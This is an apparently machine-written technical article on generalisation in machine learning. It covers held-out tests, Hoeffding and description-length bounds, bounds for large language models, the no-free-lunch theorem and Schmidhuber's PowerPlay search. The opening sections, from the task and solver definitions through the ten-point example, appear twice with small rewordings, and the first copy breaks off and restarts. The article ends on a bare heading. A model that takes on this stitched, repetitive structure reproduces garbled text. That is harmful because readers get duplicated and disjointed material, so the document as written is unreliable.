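# Generalisation in machine learning: solving untested tasks, and why a self-improving search has to test for it

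## Tasks, solvers, and the difference between tested and solved

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire abilities from examples, or from trial and error, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Generalisation is a trained program's ability to solve problems that were not among its training examples. Nearly all of machine learning's practical value depends on this ability. A spam filter, for example, is useful because it can classify new mail.

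*Understanding Machine Learning*, a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, introduces generalisation with a spam filter. The crudest version stores every e-mail the user has marked as spam and trashes a new message only if it matches a stored one. It makes no mistakes on the stored messages but cannot recognise new spam. A better version finds words that tend to appear in the stored spam and looks for them in new messages, so it can catch spam that nobody has marked yet. This step from particular cases to a broader rule is called inductive inference, and it can go wrong. The book gives the example of B. F. Skinner's hungry pigeons, which received food at regular intervals regardless of what they did and went on repeating whatever they had happened to be doing when it first arrived. A spam filter could just as easily rely on a word that appeared in a few spam messages by chance.

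Most people who build learning programs want more generalisation, but it also complicates systems that invent their own practice tasks. These systems make progress only when a new task is one they cannot yet do. A program that generalises can already do many tasks that nobody has tried on it, so a task's absence from the training record does not show that the program would fail at it.

### Tasks and solvers

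A task is a problem description together with a procedure that decides whether an attempt has solved the problem. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) proposes a program that trains itself on tasks it invents. Each task has these two parts, in the form of an identifier that the program can read and a fixed procedure for judging the outcome. The task might be to answer a certain input pattern with a certain output pattern, or to steer a robot arm to a target without hitting an obstacle. A task often includes a time limit and can include a memory limit. Sorting a list within a second is therefore a different task from sorting the same list within half a second, and a program may solve the first but fail the second.

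Engineers who test today's AI systems use nearly the same definition. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines a task as "a single test with defined inputs and success criteria". One of its examples is SWE-bench Verified, a collection of programming tasks. In each task, the AI system receives a problem report from a public Python project and tries to fix the problem. The fix counts only if the project's tests that used to fail now pass and the ones that used to pass still do.

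A task's check needs as much care as its description. Anthropic's guide mentions a defect found in another collection, Terminal-Bench, where a task can ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the check looks in one particular place. A capable program can fail that task. Anyone searching for tasks that a program cannot do will collect broken tasks along with hard ones, because both produce the same record of failures.

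The solver is the program, network or agent that attempts tasks and changes through learning. In the e-mail case it is the filter. In SWE-bench Verified it is a language model plus the surrounding software that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. Anthropic treats the combination as the thing being tested, which is sensible because changing either part can change which tasks it solves. The same language model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so whether it solves the task is a matter of how often it succeeds. The pass rate is the fraction of repeated attempts that succeed. It is easier to start with a solver that always gives the same output for the same input.

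### Ten points in a square

Suppose ten points in a square each have a label, 0 or 1. Points in the right half get a 1 and points in the left half get a 0, but the solver is never given this rule. The solver is a small neural network, a program whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a point's two coordinates and outputs a label. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels all ten points correctly. The ten points are its training set, the tasks or examples used to change the solver.

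The network was trained on only ten points, but it labels every point in the square, because its weights define a boundary with 0 on one side and 1 on the other. It therefore answers an unlimited number of tasks, though only ten have been tested.

In *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) worked with a network of this kind, which assigns one of two labels to every point of a square. They could not tell from the list of training points how the network labelled other points, so they ran it on a dense grid and plotted the labels.

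A lookup table in place of the network would have ten rows, each holding a training point and its label. It would return the right label for each of those points but nothing for any other point, however close, because it would have no matching row. The training tasks are therefore the only tasks the table can solve.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text on programs that learn from rewards, makes the same comparison.

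## Tasks, solvers, and the difference between tested and solved

Generalisation, in machine learning, is a trained program's ability to solve problems that were not among its training examples. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire abilities from examples, or from trial and error, rather than from rules a programmer writes. Nearly all of its practical value depends on generalisation, since a spam filter, for example, has to work on mail that arrives after it was trained.

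*Understanding Machine Learning*, a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, introduces generalisation with a spam filter. The crudest version stores every e-mail that the user has marked as spam and trashes a new message only if it matches a stored one. It makes no mistakes on the stored messages but cannot recognise new spam. A better version uses the same stored messages to find words that tend to appear in spam, then looks for those words in new messages, so it can catch spam that nobody has marked yet. This step from particular cases to a broader rule is called inductive inference, and it can go wrong. The book gives the example of B. F. Skinner's hungry pigeons, which received food at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and which kept repeating whatever they had been doing when it first arrived. A spam filter could similarly rely on a word that appeared in a few spam messages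 by chance.

Most people who build learning programs want more generalisation, but it also complicates one family of systems. These systems invent their own practice tasks and extend their abilities only when they cannot yet do a new task. A program that generalises can already do many tasks it has never been tested on, so a task's absence from the training record does not show that the program would fail at it.

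### Tasks and solvers

A task is a problem description together with a procedure that decides whether an attempt has solved the problem. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) proposes a program that trains itself on tasks it invents. Each task consists of an identifier that the program can read and a fixed procedure for judging the outcome. The task might be to produce a certain output pattern in response to a certain input pattern, or to steer a robot arm to a target without hitting an obstacle. Tasks often include a time limit and can also include a memory limit. Sorting a list within a second is therefore a different task from sorting it within half a second, and a program that solves the first may fail the second.

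Engineers who test today's AI systems use nearly the same definition. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines a task as "a single test with defined inputs and success criteria". One of its examples is SWE-bench Verified, a collection of programming tasks. Each task gives the AI system a problem report from a public Python project and checks its repair by running the project's tests. A repair counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that used to pass.

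The check needs as much care as the description. Anthropic mentions a defect found in another collection, Terminal-Bench, where a task can require a script without saying where to save it, even though its check accepts only one location. A capable program can fail that task. A search for tasks that a program cannot do will therefore collect broken tasks along with hard ones, because the program fails both.

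The solver is the program, network or agent that attempts tasks and changes through learning. In the e-mail case it is the filter. In SWE-bench Verified it is a language model plus the surrounding software that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. Anthropic's engineers test the two together, which is sensible because a change to either can alter which tasks get solved. The same language model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so "solved" becomes a question of how often. The pass rate is the fraction of repeated attempts that succeed. It is easier to start with a solver that always gives the same output for the same input.

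### Ten points in a square

In a simple example, ten points lie in a square, and each is labelled 1 if it is in the right half or 0 if it is in the left half. The solver never receives this rule. It is a small neural network, a program whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a point's two coordinates and outputs a label. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels all ten points correctly. These points are its training set, the tasks or examples used to change the solver.

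The network was trained on only ten points, but its weights define a boundary through the whole square, with 0 on one side and 1 on the other. It therefore labels every point in the square, and so answers an unlimited number of tasks, only ten of which were tested.

In *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) worked with a network of this kind. They ran it on a dense grid and plotted the labels to see what it did away from its training points, since they could not have learned this from the list of training points.

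A lookup table in place of the network would have ten rows, each holding a training point and its label. It would return the right label for those ten points, but it would have no row for any other point, however close. The training tasks are therefore the only tasks the table can solve.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same contrast for programs that learn from rewards. If such a program keeps its estimates in a table, with one entry for each action in each situation, each update changes a single entry and does not directly affect almost identical situations. The program therefore has to visit nearly everything it needs to know about. A network uses the same weights for all situations, so one update changes its output in many of them, for better or worse.

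However, success on an untested task is not by itself a sign of learning. When the memorising spam filter finds no match, it delivers the message to the inbox, so it handles every legitimate new e-mail correctly without having learned anything about legitimate e-mail. Likewise, a ten-row table that outputs 0 whenever it finds no matching row would be right about nearly the whole left half of the square.

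The ten points also don't determine where the network's boundary runs between them. *Meta-Learning the Inductive Biases of Simple Neural Circuits* (2022) gives an even smaller example, in which two simple networks with different numbers of layers, trained on the same three points, generalise differently for reasons that are not obvious. The difference comes from inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some explanations over others that fit the examples equally well. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David stress that no learning algorithm can succeed without one. Someone who has the full training set and knows that the network gets all of it right still has to run the network to find out its label for an eleventh point.

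Generalisation means solving tasks outside the training set, but it matters which tasks. Each point in the square gives two possible tasks, "label this point 0" and "label this point 1", and every network solves exactly one of them, even an untrained network with random weights. The trained network therefore solves no more of the possible tasks than an untrained one, and is better only on a particular range of tasks, here those whose target label follows the right-half rule. Formal measures of generalisation begin by fixing such a range.

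### Held-out tasks and remembered answers

To find out how the network does on the rest of that range, a tester can label four more points by the same rule and keep them out of training. These points form a held-out set, meaning tasks used only to measure performance. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay on how the field compares its programs, describes this split as the simple trick on which machine learning depends. Model builders may do what they like with the training part, and models are ranked by their performance on the held-out part. Four correct labels would be modest evidence about the square as a whole. They would be weaker evidence if somebody had tried a hundred networks and kept the one that got all four right, because the points would then have helped to choose the solver.

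Memorisation is success on an item that depends on that item, or a near copy, having been in the training data. A lookup table succeeds only by memorisation, but a network can memorise too. Suppose one of the ten training points, deep in the left half, is wrongly labelled 1. A flexible enough network can fit that label by predicting 1 in a small region around the point, and may still follow the right-half rule well over the rest of the square. If the network is retrained without the point, the remaining data give no reason to expect that region to appear. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that pockets of memorisation can coexist with broad generalisation. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular success depends on memorisation than whether the network as a whole memorises.

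A correct label doesn't show whether the solver saw that example in training. If there are only ten training points and the tester knows them, the tester can avoid asking about them. But language models learn from enormous, lightly filtered collections of web text, and the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out that testers neither know nor control what was in them. The model may therefore have already seen a question that is new to the tester.

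### A search that sets its own tasks

To find a task that the ten-point network cannot do, someone has to run the network on a point and compare its label with the target. Picking a point that is missing from the training set is not enough, because the network already solves one of the two tasks at every such point. Choosing the target labels by coin toss would therefore give a solved task about half the time. Srivastava and colleagues guaranteed an unsolved task by setting each new target to the opposite of the network's current label, but they still had to run the network to learn that label.

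Schmidhuber wrote that some of the search time has to go into demonstrating that newly invented tasks "are not already solvable". His framework, PowerPlay, accepts only tasks that its current solver cannot solve.

Nobody has a complete account of which tasks large language models can solve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), even developers often find it hard to predict how and why their models acquire new capabilities. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, address this by having one model invent tasks and another attempt them. Their system discards proposed tasks that are too close to those already in its archive, then runs the second model on the rest. The filter only establishes that a task is new. The trial is still needed to find out whether the model can solve it, since a task can be unlike anything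 in the archive and well within the model's reach.

A self-improving search is a loop that proposes changes to a solver, tests them and keeps those that pass. When the system also invents its own tasks, one round has three steps. For the ten-point network they might go like this:

1. **Propose a task.** The proposer, the part of the system that invents tasks, picks a point just right of the middle and asks for the label 1.
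2. **Change the solver.** Training adjusts the weights until the network outputs 1 at that point.
3. **Check.** The system confirms that the old network did not already output 1 there, which is the novelty check. It confirms that the new network does, and that the new network still labels the ten earlier points correctly, which is the retention check.

Schmidhuber's framework leaves the order of these steps open, so the novelty check can run before any training, which saves effort. Recent systems built on language models follow a similar outline, which *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) gives as task proposal, task solving and evaluation. Compilers and symbolic checkers can evaluate solutions in programming and mathematics, but creative writing has no such procedure, so evaluation there is a matter of judgement. Retention checks are also routine outside self-improving systems.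 Anthropic, for example, recommends that developers keep a permanent set of tests to answer the question, "Does the agent still handle all the tasks it used to?"

Without the novelty check, the loop can run forever and never improve the solver. The proposer can keep offering points that the network already labels correctly. Training then has nothing to correct and the other checks pass, so the list of solved tasks grows by one each round while the network stays the same. This can't happen with a lookup table that has no default answer, because it can't solve any task missing from its rows, and checking the list is enough to show that a task is new. A solver that generalises may already solve tasks that aren't on the list, so the novelty check has to test the solver itself.

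The retention check is incomplete too, because it re-examines only the tasks on the system's list. Moving the boundary to take in the eleventh point also moves it past other points that nobody has tested and flips their labels, some of which were correct. The system records the gain on the eleventh point but doesn't detect these new errors.

Any account of such a loop has to address three questions. The first is how far the solver generalises. Eleven correct labels don't show whether the network labels the rest of the square correctly, and the proposer doesn't have to choose targets that follow the right-half rule, so the list can grow while the network gets worse at the tasks someone cares about. The second is whether a proposed task is new to the solver. One run is enough to tell for the little network, but one failure is weak evidence for an agent that works for hours and succeeds on only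 some of its attempts. The third is whether a success is skill or recall. A correct label alone doesn't show whether the network had already trained on that point or a close neighbour.

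## How generalisation beyond the training set is defined and measured

Researchers use two definitions of a solver's generalisation. The first is the set of tasks the solver can solve without having been tested on them. The second is the solver's expected performance on random tasks from a stated source.

### From a set of tasks to an average

Schmidhuber uses the set, which suits a search that invents its own tasks because a newly proposed task is either in the set or not. This definition is less useful for deciding which of two solvers generalises better. A solver that can do everything its predecessor could and more is clearly better, but after most changes a solver can solve some new tasks and can no longer solve some old ones, as happens when the boundary in the square moves.

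Counting the tasks a program solves is useful only if there are finitely many tasks. Suppose one program adds any two whole numbers correctly, and another does so only when both are even. Both solve infinitely many addition tasks, and the two infinities are the same size, so the programs have equal counts. If every task instead has a positive weight, the weights sum to 1, and a program's score is the total weight of the tasks it solves, then the first program scores 1 and the second scores less. The weights can't all be equal, because adding the same positive number repeatedly eventually gives a total above 1.

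In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The range includes every environment that a program can compute, and there are infinitely many of these. They weight each environment by $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. To score an agent, they multiply its expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight and add up the results. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low, because chess carries little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

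An agent's score depends heavily on the choice of weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can depend on which machine runs the programs, and that nobody can compute the weights exactly. In practice, testers avoid the problem by choosing a source of tasks, such as the mail that arrives at one address, and weighting each task by how often it occurs.

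Task weights that sum to 1 form a probability distribution, $P$. A solver's expected performance under $P$ is the total weight of the tasks it solves, which is also the chance that it solves a random task from $P$. If the solver succeeds only some of the time, each task's weight is multiplied by the solver's pass rate on that task. This average doesn't identify which tasks the solver can solve. Two solvers that both score 90% may fail on entirely different tasks, and neither score shows whether the solver can do a particular task that a proposer has just invented.

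Schmidhuber's set leaves out tasks the solver has already seen, whereas expected performance includes them, because the source can produce a training task again. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) distinguishes error over the whole source from "off-training-set" error. If the source produces training tasks 1% of the time, the two figures differ by at most one percentage point. They can differ much more when there are few possible tasks. A lookup table that has stored six of eight equally likely tasks, and fails on the other two, has an error of 25% over the whole source and 100% outside its training set.

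### Expected error, training error and the gap

Most of the theory works with errors instead of successes. The expected error, $R$, is the probability that a solver fails on a random task from $P$. The training error, $\hat R$, is the fraction of its training tasks that it fails. The generalisation gap is $R - \hat R$. We can measure the training error exactly, but the expected error involves tasks that nobody has tried, so we have to estimate or bound it.

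A program can have a small generalisation gap and still perform badly. An untrained program that labels points by coin toss has almost no gap, because it fails on about half of any set of points, old or new. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) splits expected error into three parts: the error that would remain even with perfect knowledge of the source, the further error from failing to fit the training data, and the generalisation gap. The first part is large for a language model that predicts text, because a sentence can often continue in several ways.

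### What a held-out set guarantees

The simplest way to estimate expected error is to finish training, fix the solver, and then draw $n$ new tasks independently from $P$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far the error on these tasks is likely to stray from the expected error:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R_{\text{test}} - R| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

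A tester who accepts a probability $\delta$ of drawing a misleading set puts the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solves for the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 test items and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the margin is about 4.3 percentage points. A solver that passes 870 of the items therefore has an expected performance between about 82.7% and 91.3%, unless the test set is among the 5% of draws for which the bound may fail. The margin doesn't depend on the size of the solver or the number of tasks in the source. Halving it takes four times as many items. For the four held-out points in the square, the margin is about 68 percentage points, so even a perfect score guarantees only that the network labels at least about a third of the square correctly.

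Testing more solvers on the same items makes it more likely that at least one gets a misleading score. For $k$ solvers, this probability is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so $\ln(2/\delta)$ in the formula becomes $\ln(2k/\delta)$. With 1,000 solvers and 1,000 items, the margin grows from 4.3 to about 7.3 points. This is a small increase for a thousand times as many solvers, because their number enters the formula only through its logarithm. However, the tester must have fixed all 1,000 solvers in advance, so they can't design the next one in response to the last one's score.

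### Why short solvers get better guarantees

The training tasks can't serve as a held-out set, because training chose the solver to do well on them. Hoeffding's inequality assumes the solver was fixed before the tasks were drawn. One solution is to prove a guarantee for every solver training could have produced, including the one it did. There may be too many solvers for the formula with $k$ to be useful, but they don't all need the same margin.

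Suppose that, before seeing any data, someone fixes a code that writes each solver as a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. For any such code, the sum of $2^{-L}$ over all solvers is at most 1, where $L$ is the length of a solver's string. The permitted probability of failure can therefore be shared out, with $\delta 2^{-L}$ going to each solver of $L$ bits. Setting $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to that share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the description-length bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every solver satisfies

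$$|R - \hat R| \le \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is now the number of training tasks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, proves a version that guards only against an expected error higher than the training error, and so has $\ln(1/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(2/\delta)$. With 10,000 training tasks and $\delta = 0.05$, the two-sided bound gives these figures:

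| Length of solver | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.06 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.19 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.59 |
| about 28,800 bits | 1.00 |

Short solvers generalise better because there are few of them. Suppose the right answers to 10,000 yes-or-no tasks were coin tosses. Any one solver would match them all with probability $2^{-10{,}000}$. There are at most $2^{1{,}000}$ solvers of 1,000 bits, so the chance that any of them matches is at most $2^{-9{,}000}$. A 1,000-bit solver that answers every training task correctly therefore almost certainly captures a real regularity. A 10,000-bit solver could store the answers. Its training error would then be zero, but the bound on its expected error would be 0.59, which is worse than guessing.

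An error rate can't exceed 1, so an upper bound of 1 or more is vacuous, meaning it gives no information. With 10,000 training tasks, the bound becomes vacuous when the solver reaches about 3.6 kilobytes, which is tiny for a modern program. A longer solver may still generalise well, but the bound can't guarantee it.

Wilson's procedure is to train a network by any method, measure its training error, compress it as much as possible, and use the file size plus a small correction as $L$. A network with millions of weights can have a short file if the weights contain much less information than they could hold. He cites a bound of this kind under which, with at least 95% probability, such a network's error on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, is at most 16.6%.

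Wilson uses the description-length bound to argue that deep learning is less mysterious than it seems. Older theory measured the flexibility of the whole family of solvers, often by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Large networks are flexible enough to fit random labels, which makes the older bounds vacuous. The description-length bound penalises only the complexity of the solver that training picked, so a flexible family does no harm if training tends to pick simple members of it. Wilson's example is a 15th-order polynomial with a heavier penalty on the higher powers, which it uses only when fitting the data requires them. In his tests, it matched or beat both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every training-set size.

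Schmidhuber relies on the same principle when he expects PowerPlay's drive to compress its solver to improve generalisation. However, the condition "before seeing any data" needs care when a search rewrites its own solver. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a learner that starts with simple polynomials and allows itself one more power whenever this improves its score. Without a cap, the VC dimension of the solvers it can reach may grow indefinitely. The paper proves that guarantees valid for every possible data source hold if and only if this VC dimension stays bounded. It proposes accepting a change only if the change improves performance on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the family of solvers below a size limit that depends on the amount of training data. The description-length bound is more permissive. It allows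 an agent to search an unlimited family, provided that the code was fixed at the start and the bound includes a penalty for the length of the final solver.

### Bounds for large language models

A language model with 4 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 64 billion bits. If that length is used directly in the formula, the bound falls below 1 only with more than 22 billion independent training examples. Researchers have found several ways to get the bound below 1 with fewer examples, each with its own drawback.

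One way to bound a large language model's generalisation error is to treat each token, rather than each document, as a data point. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and a training collection contains far more of them than documents. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, using mathematics that allows for the dependence between neighbouring tokens. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights. Earlier bounds had required compressing models so severely that they wrote poor text.

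Finzi and colleagues tightened this approach by accounting for how much a model's loss varies from token to token. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Guessing evenly among 50,000 possible tokens gives a loss of about 11, and the models they discuss reach about 2. In a typical case their bound adds about 1.8, which limits the expected loss to roughly 3.8. They tested the theory on Pythia, a family of openly documented models, and the bound improved as the models grew. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it failed to compress properly. The guarantee covers only new tokens in contexts from the training data, as if the next token in a training document had come out differently. It does not directly cover new documents.

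Other bounds are only slightly better than random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. This used a calibration set of size 200,000. With 32,000, the bound rose to 20.11 and became vacuous. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound was 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing and a measured loss of 6.43. The two non-vacuous bounds show that the models do better than guessing, but they are about twice the measured loss.

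A search can also leave the model unchanged and look for a better prompt, the instructions placed before each question. Only the prompt then has to be described. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 take about 312 bits, which gives a gap of at most 0.10 with 10,000 examples but 0.74 with 200. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) handles such small samples by giving more weight in advance to prompts likely to be good, which in effect shortens their codes.

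In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) apply the same idea to training. They start from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and treat it as given, so $L$ covers only the change that training makes to it. The training rewards answers that an automatic check accepts. To keep the change short, they first train a "teacher" model without a tight size limit, then train a "student" to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and round those numbers to five levels. The student's change was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

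They did this for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with about 440,000 to 2.5 million training questions in each. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51 points above the original model's accuracy and within 6–11 points of the student's measured accuracy. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so they ran 64 attempts at each of 4,096 questions, which made the uncertainty from this variation negligible. This is by far the strongest result of the group, since it shows that the student learned something that carries over to new questions from the same source. It assumes that the original model was not influenced by the training questions, which is hard to verify for a model trained on web text.

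*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) objects that any bound that depends on compression applies to the compressed model and may not hold for the original. The bound for the LLaMA2 models, for example, covers versions with their weights cut to two bits. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, which makes them worth having guarantees about. Testing a model on 1,000 held-out questions gives a tighter estimate of how good it is, with a margin of 4.3 points, and requires no compression. The description-length bounds are useful mostly because they help to explain why training on some tasks produces success on others.

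### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible problems, every learning algorithm has the same error outside its training set. This seems to contradict the idea that some learning methods are better than others everywhere, which the bounds above might suggest because they hold for any source of tasks.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tried six of them and must predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four possible outcomes for the two untried kinds. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both in one case, right about only one in two cases, and wrong about both in the remaining case, so its average error across the four is one half. This holds for a learner that continues the pattern in the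 first six bowls, one that predicts the opposite, and one that ignores those bowls. The same was true in the ten-point example, where every network, trained or not, solved exactly one of the two possible tasks at each point.

Researchers commonly choose between learning algorithms by cross-validation, which compares them on data kept out of their training and picks the best. Anti-cross-validation makes the same comparison but picks the worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) shows that the two methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

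The theorem counts only errors outside the training set, since otherwise a learner could gain by memorising. It also gives every possible labelling equal weight, so each unseen label is equally likely to take any value, whatever the seen labels were. Under this assumption, all algorithms perform equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an early reply that this amounts to a "uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

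Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue from data that real tasks differ from random ones. At most about one in 500,000 random labellings can be shortened by 20 bits. But they used trained networks to compress the labels of real image and table datasets far below their raw size, which all but rules out uniformly random labels. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. These networks still had non-trivial guarantees of generalisation, which suggests that quite different real problems tend to follow simple rules. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already argued that a general bias towards simplicity could let one algorithm succeed on all structured problems.

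Wolpert uses the uniform average as a tool and doesn't claim that the world is uniform. He answers these replies by arguing that non-uniformity alone doesn't show which algorithm to use, since some non-uniform distributions favour anti-cross-validation. An algorithm does well when its biases match the actual distribution of problems, and he thinks arguments from simplicity assume such a match. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has given no good reason for starting from the uniform distribution either. They keep the weaker conclusion that any algorithm using only data will fail in some situation where another would succeed. The compression results make a good practical case that simplicity has been a useful bias so far, but relying on it for the next problem is itself an inductive step.

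The theorem is consistent with the earlier bounds. If labels are random, no short solver fits them, so the description-length bound remains true but guarantees nothing. Held-out tests would also still work, and would nearly always show scores close to 50%. A perfect score on 1,000 yes-or-no items would have a probability of $2^{-1{,}000}$, so seeing one would be excellent evidence that the source of those items is not random in the way the theorem assumes.

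### When the source of tasks changes

That evidence applies only to tasks from the same source as those items. If later tasks come from elsewhere, a change known as distribution shift, the held-out score may be a poor guide to performance on them. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 held-out points only from the top half of the square, and the network labels 98% of them correctly. Its boundary might run straight down the middle of the top half and swerve to one side in the bottom half. Testing a million more points from the top half would shrink the margin of error, but the score would still measure accuracy only in that half.

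How much a solver's error can rise depends on what share of the new source's tasks are ones the old source never produced. If a solver has an expected error of 2%, and a tenth of its later tasks are of a new kind while the rest are as before, its error could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%. If half are new, the range is 1% to 51%. The error can also rise when familiar tasks appear in new proportions. For example, a spam filter might have an error of 2% because it fails only on one type of message, which makes up 4% of the mail, and gets half of those wrong. If that type grows to 60% of the mail, the error rises to 30%, even though the filter hasn't changed.

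Zhu and colleagues state this limit for their own bounds, which fail when the source of the data changes, unless labelled data from the new source is available. If the solver is chosen without looking at that data, the data serves as a new held-out test, and the bound needs only a Hoeffding margin, with no penalty for length. For language models, even the original source is hard to define. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about these models, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) note that the usual assumption of independent examples from a single source doesn't capture the mixed text of the web.

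Training on many kinds of problem helps with the gap but doesn't remove this limit. Gan and colleagues describe a bound for a system that learns several kinds at once, in which $L$ is the length needed to describe all the solvers together. With ten kinds of problem and 1,000 examples of each, ten separate solvers of 1,000 bits need 10,000 bits, and the bound on the average gap is about 0.59. If the solvers share 900 bits and differ in only 100 each, the total is 1,900 bits and the bound falls to about 0.26. Reusing skills therefore improves the guarantee, but it still covers only new examples of the same ten kinds, not an eleventh.

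A search that sets its own tasks continually changes the source they come from, and it selects tasks that the present solver fails. The solver can therefore score 99% on a held-out set from a fixed source and still solve none of the tasks that pass the novelty check. The growing list of solved tasks isn't a random sample from any fixed source either, so passing every retention check gives no Hoeffding estimate of performance on other tasks. To find out whether the search also improves the solver on tasks that someone cares about, a tester has to choose a source of such tasks separately and keep a sample of them out of the search.

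## PowerPlay: a search that accepts only tasks its present solver cannot solve

PowerPlay invents tasks to train a solver, and accepts a task only after showing that the present solver fails on it. Schmidhuber modelled it on infants, who try out eye and finger movements, set themselves small tasks and get bored with each once they can do it. He hoped that a program trained this way would collect skills it could later reuse on problems set by people.

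PowerPlay searches for a task and a solver together, whereas a conventional search looks for a solver for a fixed task. There are many more task-solver pairs than solvers, but the search may still finish sooner because it can pick a task that is easy to learn next.

### One round of the search

The search tries candidate programs. Each one writes a task and a new version of the solver, then runs the checks. In the pseudocode below, `s[i]` is the solver after `i` rounds and `T[i]` is the task accepted in round `i`.

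```
start with some solver s[0]
for i = 1, 2, 3, ...
    repeat
        choose a candidate program p and give it limited time to
            invent a task T
            build a solver q by modifying s[i-1]
            show that s[i-1] fails T                 (novelty check)
            show that q solves T
            show that q solves T[1], ..., T[i-1]     (retention check)
    until p has shown all three
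    T[i] = T
    s[i] = q
    store p, T[i] and s[i]
```

Most candidates run out of time or fail a check, and the search moves on to the next. After a success, later candidates can read the stored programs, tasks and solvers and reuse parts of them.

A task has four parts, $(I, J, t, n)$:

- $I$ is the input that tells the solver which task to attempt.
- $J$ is the goal test, a program that examines the record of the attempt and decides whether it succeeded. For simple pattern tasks, a required output takes its place.
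- $t$ is the time limit, in steps.
- $n$ is the size limit. The solver itself must be shorter than $n$ bits.

The input can combine the address of an image with a code for a question about it. One code might come to mean "does this image contain a black pixel?" and another "does it show a cow?", so one image can provide many tasks.

Because a task includes its limits, improving an old skill can count as a new task. Schmidhuber suggests requiring a minimum improvement, since otherwise the search could spend many rounds saving only one step in each.

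The retention check is harder to run when the solver acts in a changing world, because nobody can repeat an old task exactly. In the strict version of PowerPlay, the check replays the inputs recorded during the original success and tests whether the new solver responds with the same actions. Reaching the same goal under changed conditions counts as a different task. The check therefore covers only remembered behaviour, and passing it is no evidence that the solver can handle variations on an old task.

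PowerPlay can use various methods to choose candidates. The one with the best theoretical backing comes from an earlier system, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS). In *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving*, Schmidhuber applied OOPS to tasks that he had chosen himself. Each candidate has a probability, for example $2^{-L}$ for a program of $L$ bits, and may run for that fraction of an overall time limit. If no candidate succeeds, the limit doubles. A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps finishes once the limit reaches $2^{20}$, about a million steps, and so does an 11-bit program that needs 500. In PowerPlay, those steps include inventing the task, changing the solver and running every check, so the search favours tasks that are quick to describe, learn and check.

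### Why the loop stalls without a novelty check

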